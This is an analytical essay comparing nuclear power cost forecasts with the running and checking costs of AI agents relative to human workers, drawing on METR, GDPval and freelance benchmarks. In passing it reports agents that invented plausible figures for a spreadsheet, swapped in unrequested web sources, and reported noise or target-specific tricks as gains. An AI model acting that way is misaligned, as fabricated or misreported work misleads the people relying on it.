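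Nobody had built this Westinghouse design, the AP1000, in the US before. Parts made off site arrived with defects. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the design, regulators ruled that the containment building had to withstand an aircraft strike, so the company had to change it. The owners of two more AP1000s in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017, after spending $9 billion.

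Small modular reactors are meant to avoid such troubles by moving the work into factories, where each unit can be a copy of the last. Forecasters give them learning rates of up to 10%, the top of the range for nuclear power. The American company NuScale planned to build six of the reactors near Idaho Falls for a group of Utah towns and other local utilities. NRECA (2023), the association of US electric cooperatives, reports that the target price of the power rose from $55 per megawatt-hour ($58 according to the energy writer Yurman) to $89 in January 2023, while the estimated construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The partners cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had signed up for the power.

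NuScale blamed inflation and interest rates. *Nuclear reactor deal collapse challenges Portland company's clean energy plan* (OPB, 2023) reports that the price of some components had risen by as much as 106%. That is a reasonable excuse, since engineers can't be expected to predict inflation, but the project's estimated cost had also doubled between 2016 and 2020, before prices surged. NuScale never built any of the six reactors, so these costs were only estimates, and the project offers no evidence on whether factory production would have made later reactors cheap.

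### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987, using the same reactor design and 61 cost accounts, to find out what the estimates had missed. Indirect costs, such as engineers' office work, on-site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll taxes and insurance, accounted for 72% of the increase. The other 28% came from the plant's equipment and materials and the labor to install them. An engineer with a complete and correctly priced list of parts would therefore have missed most of the increase.

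Part of the indirect cost came from changing the design during construction. Running a pipe through a beam is easy while the beam is still a drawing. Once the beam has been made, workers have to cut a hole in it on site, reinforce it or reroute the pipe, and other crews may have to stop until the engineers decide. Such changes were constant because US regulators often applied new rules to plants already under construction. For some batches of concrete work at the South Carolina plant, the paperwork for design changes was twice as thick as the drawings. These changes add to engineering costs and waste site workers' time, but Eash-Gates and colleagues do not report their share separately.

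Wasted time added a lot to the cost. In a 1980 study that the Institute for Progress cites, workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Overall productivity in US construction fell by about 14% over the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined, but at nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast. At Vogtle and in South Carolina, crews took three to four times as long to install steel as industry guidelines assumed, and eight to thirteen times as long to install concrete.

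Suppose an estimate allows $100 for concrete and $100 for the labor to place it. If the crew works at a tenth of the assumed speed, the labor costs $1,000 and the total is $1,100 instead of $200, even though the drawings, the wage and the price of concrete were all correct.

The researchers traced causes in more detail for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of that increase to research and redesign, another 30% to safety inspections and supervision that interrupted work on site, and about 40% to crews getting slower for other reasons, such as poor morale and missing supplies. These shares depend on the researchers' judgment about what caused each change, and the building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of the cost of the plant. The Institute for Progress uses the 30% for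 safety as a minimum share for regulation in the rising cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but a figure for one building over a different period doesn't support that estimate.

For the AP1000, Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor without an operator's help. This also let it use cheaper steel and install it faster. But each layer now had to stand on its own, so the steel had to be five times as thick, and the extra material and labor cost more than the design saved. Prefabricated modules did not restore productivity either, because workers still had to weld, pipe and wire each module after lifting it into place.

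Some costs became clear only after people had studied more closely how reactors fail, or had seen one fail. Designers did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Tornado rules came after an application to build where tornadoes were common. Experts thought a meltdown was extraordinarily unlikely until a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10% to the labor cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials. Gilbert and colleagues cite estimates of $259 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $166 billion for Fukushima. Construction budgets did not include these costs, most of which the public paid.

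Operating costs were much more predictable. In France they stayed flat from 1984, at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour, even though EDF had to make expensive repairs to whole series of reactors that shared a flaw, which is a drawback of standardization.

### What China repeated

China provides the best recent evidence that nuclear costs need not rise. Using public sources, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China's overnight construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. In the decades before that, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the US and at least twofold in France. The B1M, a construction news channel, reports that China now builds nuclear plants for around $2 a watt, about half the usual French cost, while US plants can cost $15 a watt.

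Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replacing imports. China first bought foreign reactors, using its own firms for civil engineering and simple components. From 2005, Chinese firms also made complex, safety-critical parts. Some Chinese components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. China built about 30 reactors of just two domestic types, under stable regulation and with cheap state loans. Most take five or six years to build, about half as long as reactors in France or the US.

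Unlike solar panel costs, China's reactor costs stopped falling after it had replaced much of its imported equipment with domestic equipment, a switch a country can make only once. It went on to build dozens of reactors. Standard designs and continuous building seem to have kept its costs stable, a considerable achievement in this industry, but not to have steadily lowered them. The French 900-megawatt reactors were similar. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that their costs rose only modestly within the series.

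The Chinese cost figures are open to doubt. They exclude interest, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found little independently verified cost data from China, Japan or South Korea. Chinese planners have also been too optimistic about how much capacity would be built. CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the government missed its nuclear capacity targets in three successive five-year plans, though it has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022.

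### What each method would have forecast

Farmer and Lafond left nuclear power out of their test of trend extrapolation, but Grubler's figures allow a rough version of it. From 1974 to 1984, French costs rose from 4,200 francs per kilowatt to 7,000, or about 5% a year. Continuing that trend gives 9,500 francs for 1990 and 12,300 for the last reactors, around 1995. Grubler's estimates of the actual costs are 10,000 and 14,500, so the forecasts would have been 5% and 15% too low. These errors are far smaller than that of a budget set at a third of the final cost. However, an outsider could not have made these forecasts at the time, because the French did not make the spending data public until about 2000.

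In the US, extrapolation would have failed when utilities most needed a reliable forecast. Koomey and colleagues note that overnight costs seemed to fall for the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again for the reactors that utilities bought as finished plants between 1964 and 1967. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1967 would have expected nuclear power to get cheaper, but costs rose about ninefold over the next decade. The margin of error on so short a record would have been wide, but probably not wide enough to include that increase. The early reactors were also much smaller and simpler than the plants of the 1970s, so the trend came from a different product.

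Way and colleagues observe that nuclear power expanded in the 1970s about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades, yet only the newer technologies got cheaper. Grubler suspects that the cause is the technology itself, because reactors are so large and complex that builders get few chances to repeat anything, and experience tends to add complications. The Chinese and Korean cost records are evidence against the strongest form of that view, but no country has a well-documented fall in nuclear costs comparable to solar's.

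Integrated assessment models did no better. The modellers who set floors under the cost of solar power also assumed that nuclear power would get cheaper with experience. They overestimated the cost of solar and underestimated the cost of nuclear, so a forecaster can't correct both errors by always adjusting in the same direction.

The accuracy of bottom-up estimates seems to have depended more on whether anyone had built the same thing under similar conditions than on how detailed the estimates were. Nuclear engineers knew the parts of a reactor in great detail but still missed most of the cost, which came from assembling those parts on a particular site under changing rules. American utilities repeatedly bought the same reactor, much as firms now buy the same AI model, but the plants still differed because the surrounding building, the crew and the regulations changed nearly every time.

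## Whether AI agents are getting cheaper relative to people

The running cost of an AI agent is fairly easy to observe, because tokens have a listed price and METR publishes how many tokens models used on its tasks. METR has also timed skilled people doing the same tasks. Yet two analyses of METR's data, published within months of each other, reached opposite conclusions about whether the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

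*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time-horizon measure and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. It finds that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas the longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Researchers disagree about what is driving this growth.

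Time-horizon estimates for individual models are noisy at this length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models were past the easy stretch by March 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

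An agent's horizon can grow because developers have trained a better model or because operators spend more on each task. If the horizon and the cost per task both grow tenfold, the cost ratio (the agent's running cost divided by the cost of a person) stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, the ratio rises, and break-even dates estimated from METR's trend will be too early.

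### Ord's hourly rates

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), set out to measure this. He estimates that the number of tokens a model generates per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. To compare models, he defines an hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a person would take to do the same task. If running the agent costs $20 and a person would take two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if the agent finishes in five minutes.

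When Ord asked METR for its spending on each model, METR replied that the figures would not answer his question, because it runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the budget per task. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for agents rise steeply and then flatten.

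Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The first is the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. Spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10% below this point and by less than 10% above it. The second is the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that this second definition is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to what METR reports in its headline results.

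| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A task at o3's full horizon costs $525 with o3 and $180 with the engineer, who is far more likely to finish it.

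Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He infers that METR's trend comes partly from growth in spending that can't continue, and that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind that trend. He considers the best agents a poor guide to what people can afford to use.

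Ord acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so their costs could be several times too high. This matters a good deal because these are the models that look most expensive. Some curves turn upward at the end because a model submitted its answer only when its budget had nearly run out. The chart covers few models, and Ord neither plotted hourly cost against release date nor fitted a trend line. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, showed the same link between horizon and cost in more models, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

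### Budgets and actual spending

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs. For each successful run, it multiplied the number of tokens by the model's average token price, then divided the result by what a person would have cost. It then took each model's median cost ratio on successful tasks that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. The median was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, 3% is $3.60 for work that would take the engineer an hour.

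The two results differ so much because Ord used the budget per task that a model needs to reach its full horizon, while the reply used what the model spent. METR fits a single curve to tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises a model's estimated horizon even if that horizon is only two hours. Such successes are expensive, and a model reaches its full horizon only if the budget per task covers them.

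Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon typically costs $2 to run on the two-hour tasks it completes, and $40 on the occasional eight-hour task. With a limit of $2 per task, METR would have to count the eight-hour successes as failures, and the estimated horizon would drop below two hours. The model needs a limit of $40 to reach its full horizon. Ord's method divides that $40 by two hours and gives $20 an hour, but the model cost $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones.

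Similarly, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit above $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median actual spending on successful tasks near the horizon. Because this error varies sevenfold between models, it could easily produce a false trend or hide a real one.

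The author of the reply also tested how much slower progress would have been under a spending limit. For each task length, the chance of an affordable success is

P(success and affordable) = P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. It has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether spending is unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. At the rate for Ord's engineer, the tightest cap is $3.75 an hour. Some models drop out of the comparison at that cap, but the rest improved just as fast.

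This is the best evidence on the original question, but the limit is a share of the human cost, so it allows ten times as many dollars for a twenty-hour task as for a two-hour task. The cost of using agents has risen per task, roughly in proportion to the task's length. It has not needed to rise per hour of human work, which is the increase Ord was concerned about.

METR's David Rein gave an estimate consistent with the lower costs in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), recorded in September 2025. He said that METR's agents were limited to about 8 million tokens per task, and he thought that even on the longer tasks these tokens cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge. But he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to make better use of extra computing.

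### How far to trust the 3%

The 3% figure has a selection problem, as acknowledged in the reply. Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap for their length. They are more likely to fail a two-hour task that needs $100 of exploration, and the median for successful runs excludes those failures. Adding the failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail, but made little difference for most other models. Including failed runs can't fully correct the problem, because a failed run doesn't show how much a success would have cost, or whether any amount would have been enough.

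The 3% ratio therefore applies only to work that agents can already do. It understates the cost of an average two-hour task, because agents fail half of such tasks. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a firm pays for two runs per success, which raises the ratio to 6%, not counting the cost of finding and repairing the failures. Repeated attempts could raise the share of completed tasks from about half to about two-thirds at most. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

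The human cost is also uncertain. METR's testers are skilled but start with no knowledge of the project, so METR thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert needs. If someone who knows the project can finish in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 12%, which is still far below the cost of a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 3% ratio anywhere from 1.3% to 7%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, so the trend in horizons is more reliable than their level.

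A low ratio also applies only to the kinds of task that METR tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. Extrapolating from METR's results gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from a different index of AI capability, not a METR measurement, and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is large enough that a firm should not assume an agent can do the firm's own two-hour tasks for $7.

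### The falling cost of a fixed task

The reply to Ord found no rise and no clear fall in the ratio of agent cost to human cost near each model's horizon. At the limit of what they can do, agents seem to have stayed at about the same small fraction of human cost. They have become cheaper mainly on tasks that earlier models could already do.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three instead of nearly nine. Over eight months, that is equivalent to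 a factor of about five per year, the lower end of Epoch's range.

Several improvements help lower the cost of AI agents. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and train models to reason more briefly, while chips and their software become more efficient. Epoch AI points out that Ord's chart could not show much of this because it included only models that were among the best available when they were released.

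Token prices are a poor substitute for this measure. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but flagship prices showed almost no trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Extrapolating flagship prices would suggest that AI is not getting cheaper. Extrapolating prices for the cheapest class would suggest that costs nearly halve each year, still a much slower decline than Epoch's estimate. Neither series includes the savings from using fewer tokens or from replacing a large model with a newer small one.

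The 5 to 10 estimate is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance, with a 40-fold fall for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI now considers that evidence less than ideal, because it leaves out reasoning models and because developers may have trained their models to do well on those tests. The newer estimate could have a milder version of the second problem, since distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. There is also probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, which could slow the decline in prices.

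Costs can fall this quickly for old tasks while rising at the frontier. Suppose the best agent has a two-hour horizon, its cost ratio at that horizon stays at 3%, horizons grow tenfold a year, and an engineer charges $120 an hour:

| | Cost of a two-hour task | Cost of a twenty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $240 | $2,400 |
| Best agent this year | $7.20 | Beyond its horizon |
| Agents next year | $0.72 to $1.44 | $72 |

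Next year's most ambitious run costs ten times as much as this year's, yet the original task costs a fifth to a tenth of what it did. Whether costs appear to be rising or falling therefore depends on whether one tracks the bill for the latest model or the cost of repeating the same task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more costly models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending. This shows that spending matters, but it is compatible with the reply to Ord, because it compares scores at a fixed cost in dollars, whereas the limits in that reply rose with the length of the task.

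Ord has also argued that the way developers now improve models makes them expensive to run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Ord thinks this training helps largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs. Unlike the training, longer outputs cost money every time someone uses the model. In the figures he took from OpenAI's announcement of o1, the model's score on a mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computing during use, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Matching the larger gain would take two such increases in training, or 10,000 times more.

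Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but it doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from its charts' horizontal axes, the charts had few points, and in a separate comparison one training method gained more than twice as much from extra computing as another. It mainly argues that a high initial cost doesn't last. If an AI system could first build the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000, the fastest plausible decline would cut that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

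If Ord's highest figure is right, o3 costs $350 an hour, 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an agent could match the engineer's price within six to eight months. Running cost could therefore delay the break-even date by months, but is unlikely to delay it by decades.

### When more money favours people

An hourly rate makes sense for a task with a clear finish but is less useful for open-ended work, such as making a program run faster, where a firm can always pay for a little more improvement. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for such work, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

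An agent that outperforms a person when each has a budget of $1,000 may not do so when each has $10,000, even if a firm runs the agent ten times. METR compares this to apple picking. The agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, so a second run adds few more. People pick more slowly but can reach higher branches, so a larger budget favours them.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes over 82 records. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimate based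 on the submitted code was 10 hours for each 1%, which METR raised to about 16 because the model's estimates had been lower than the contestants' own figures. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 for each 1%.

The true cost of the human labor is probably higher. One contestant estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per improvement that the two contestants reported.

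METR then had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. When METR reran the agents' solutions, it found that the gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so those models had an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labor would have made it 4% faster.

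These horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Other features of the test bias the result in both directions. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would waste fewer of them. The agents also started from a program that already included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy gains. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

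Ord was right that agents get less and less from each additional dollar. The test also shows that tokens can be a small part of the cost of running an agent. In a run where experiments take 80% of the money, a cost ratio based on tokens would leave out most of the spending.

The exact horizons are already out of date because developers have since released several models stronger than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest in the test. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, based mainly on its strong results on a budget version of the same speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. The expenditure horizon for the best models is therefore probably well above $3,300. If an agent's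 returns stop falling below those of people, people will not be the better buy for that kind of work at any budget.

### Why AI bills can exceed salaries

One agent run on NanoGPT could cost $10,000 in five days. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes, a researcher would earn $6,000 in a 40-hour week. A company that ran the agent every week would spend more on it than on the researcher, but this comparison alone doesn't prove that agents cost more than people.

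A firm's total bill for AI agents can rise even as the cost per task falls, if the number of tasks grows fast enough. Suppose a software firm gives agents 1,000 tasks a month at $10 each. The cost drops to $2, so the firm starts asking agents to review every code change and to try several solutions to each problem. It now runs 10,000 tasks a month, and its monthly bill has doubled from $10,000 to $20,000 even though each task costs 80% less. If the firm also starts giving agents longer tasks, the bill rises further.

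Agents can do a very large volume of work because they are fast and a firm can run many at once. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Suppose an engineer who earns $120 an hour supervises ten agents, each working four times as fast as a person. Together the agents do 40 human-hours of work every hour. If each task costs 3% of what a person would charge, the AI bill is $144 an hour, which is more than the engineer's pay.

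The $144 is well spent only if the firm needed enough of the work. If it would otherwise have paid people for 10 of those 40 hours, and the other 30 are worthless to it, it spends $144 to avoid $1,200 in wages, an effective cost ratio of 12%. If it would have paid for only one hour, it spends $144 to avoid $120 in wages, and hiring someone for that hour would have been cheaper.

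## Costs beyond the model: failures, checking and integration

Suppose a person does a job for $100 and an agent can attempt it for $3 in tokens. The cost ratio is 3%, about what METR's records suggest for tasks that the best agents can complete. But someone has to check the agent's result before the firm uses it, and do the job by hand if the result is wrong.

### When an agent saves money despite its failures

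Let r be the running cost, k the cost of checking one result, h the cost of a person doing the job, and p the agent's success rate. The firm pays r and k every time, and also pays h whenever the agent fails:

expected cost = r + k + (1 − p) × h

The agent saves money if this total is less than h, which happens when

p > (r + k) / h

With r = $3, k = $30 and h = $100, the agent has to succeed more than 33% of the time to save money. At a 50% success rate the job costs $83 on average, and at 90% it costs $43. An agent that never failed would still cost $33, because the firm would pay for tokens and checking. Free tokens would lower the required success rate only from 33% to 30%, while halving the cost of checking would lower it to 18%.

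The firm could also run the agent again after a failure. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a good result costs (r + k)/p on average, or $66 at a 50% success rate. The condition for saving money is the same as before, but the saving is larger. However, METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that attempts are often not independent. If an agent always succeeds on half the jobs and always fails on the rest, retrying once after each failure raises the average cost from $83 to $99.50, which removes nearly all the saving.

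### Errors that checking misses

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose instead that the checker catches a share s of the bad results, and that each one missed costs c to put right later. Then

expected cost = r + k + (1 − p) × (s × h + (1 − s) × c)

If the agent is right 90% of the time and the checker catches four out of five bad results, 2% of jobs go out with an error. The expected cost per job is $41 plus 2% of c, the cost of a missed error, so the agent saves money as long as c is less than $2,950. If c is $5,000, the agent has to be right about 94% of the time to break even, instead of 33%.

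People make mistakes too, so only the extra errors count against the agent. If a person working alone makes a $5,000 error in 1% of jobs, the person costs $150 per job on average, including errors. The agent that is right 90% of the time is then slightly cheaper, at about $145 per job, including the mistakes people make in the jobs they redo.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) defines the "break-even defect cost" as the largest loss from a missed error at which AI is still worth using, and calculates it for an experiment with management consultants. The researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the AI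 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

The damage an AI agent's error causes has little to do with how much the agent costs to run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that an agent can delete data or write to the wrong record using very few tokens, and that some of this damage is irreversible. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* adds the risks of breaking rules and losing customers' trust. A forecaster who tracks only token costs would miss all of these risks.

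### What agents have cost on realistic tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared 48 freelancers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a logo. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, about 4% and 10% of the freelancers' price.

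The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the company reports it had received and, without being asked, used different ones from the web. Another could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented figures. To catch this, a checker would have had to compare the figures with the bills, which is much of the original job.

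If the more expensive agent succeeded half the time, a firm could spend up to $10 checking each result before the agent stopped saving money. If tokens were free, it could spend $12.40. Both amounts are several times the running cost, but they may not pay for a careful check.

The freelancers who used AI tools for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to verify and debug the result. The tools may not explain all of the slowdown, because the freelancers chose how to use AI and less skilled ones may have been more likely to hand over the whole task.

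This burden can shrink quickly. In METR's randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. Lijo reports that in a late-2025 follow-up, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, but only nine had returned and METR warned that the sample was selective.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closest to measuring the quantities in the formula. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as legal documents and sales forecasts. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if another expert preferred it to the professional's own work. Otherwise, the professional did the task from scratch.

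| Model | Success rate | Times cheaper, counting only running cost | Times cheaper with review and one attempt | Times cheaper with review and repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

With review at $86 and human work at $361, the formula implies that a model must succeed more than about 24% of the time to save money. GPT-4o succeeded less often than that, so using it cost more than doing the work by hand, and repeated attempts increased the loss. The other three models exceeded 24%. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt, but review and repair brought the total to $307. Unless review also got cheaper, even a model that never failed would only reduce the cost of these tasks to about a quarter of the cost of human work.

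These figures probably understate how useful GPT-5 is, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts rated the losing attempts, they judged only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only those, the success rate would be roughly 82% and the average cost about $151, less than half the human cost. The researchers also left out the review that human work normally gets.

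The calculation also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or just under 2% of all attempts. If reviewers missed one in five of these, the $210 saved on each task would cover an average loss of up to about $57,000 per missed mistake. That is ample for a sales presentation but perhaps not for a medical record. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so its success rate is out of date, but a better model does not by itself reduce the time a reviewer needs to read a long legal document.

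*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test. Its 240 projects come from freelancers and include architecture, animation, audio and web applications. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

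In a July 2026 update, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though press reports gave 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The Center probably finished the test later, since 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240.

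A sixfold improvement in nine months is very fast, but 15.8% is too low for a firm to hand over every project. By the formula, doing so would save money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than $95 a project (15.8% of $600). 新智元 reports that the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50, though actual spending may have been lower. A sensible firm would hand over only the kinds of project that agents usually complete, but it would need a way to identify them.

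### Checking only the doubtful results

A firm can also save on checking by accepting some results without reviewing them. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed READY, a method for finding the cheapest mix of agent and human work that meets a required level of reliability. They tested it on 750 audits of medical records, where a typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

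Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. READY accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. With the running cost fixed, the cheapest policy is the one that sends the fewest cases to people:

reliability = accepted share × accuracy of accepted verdicts + reviewed share × accuracy of reviewers

cost = running cost + reviewed share × cost of a human review

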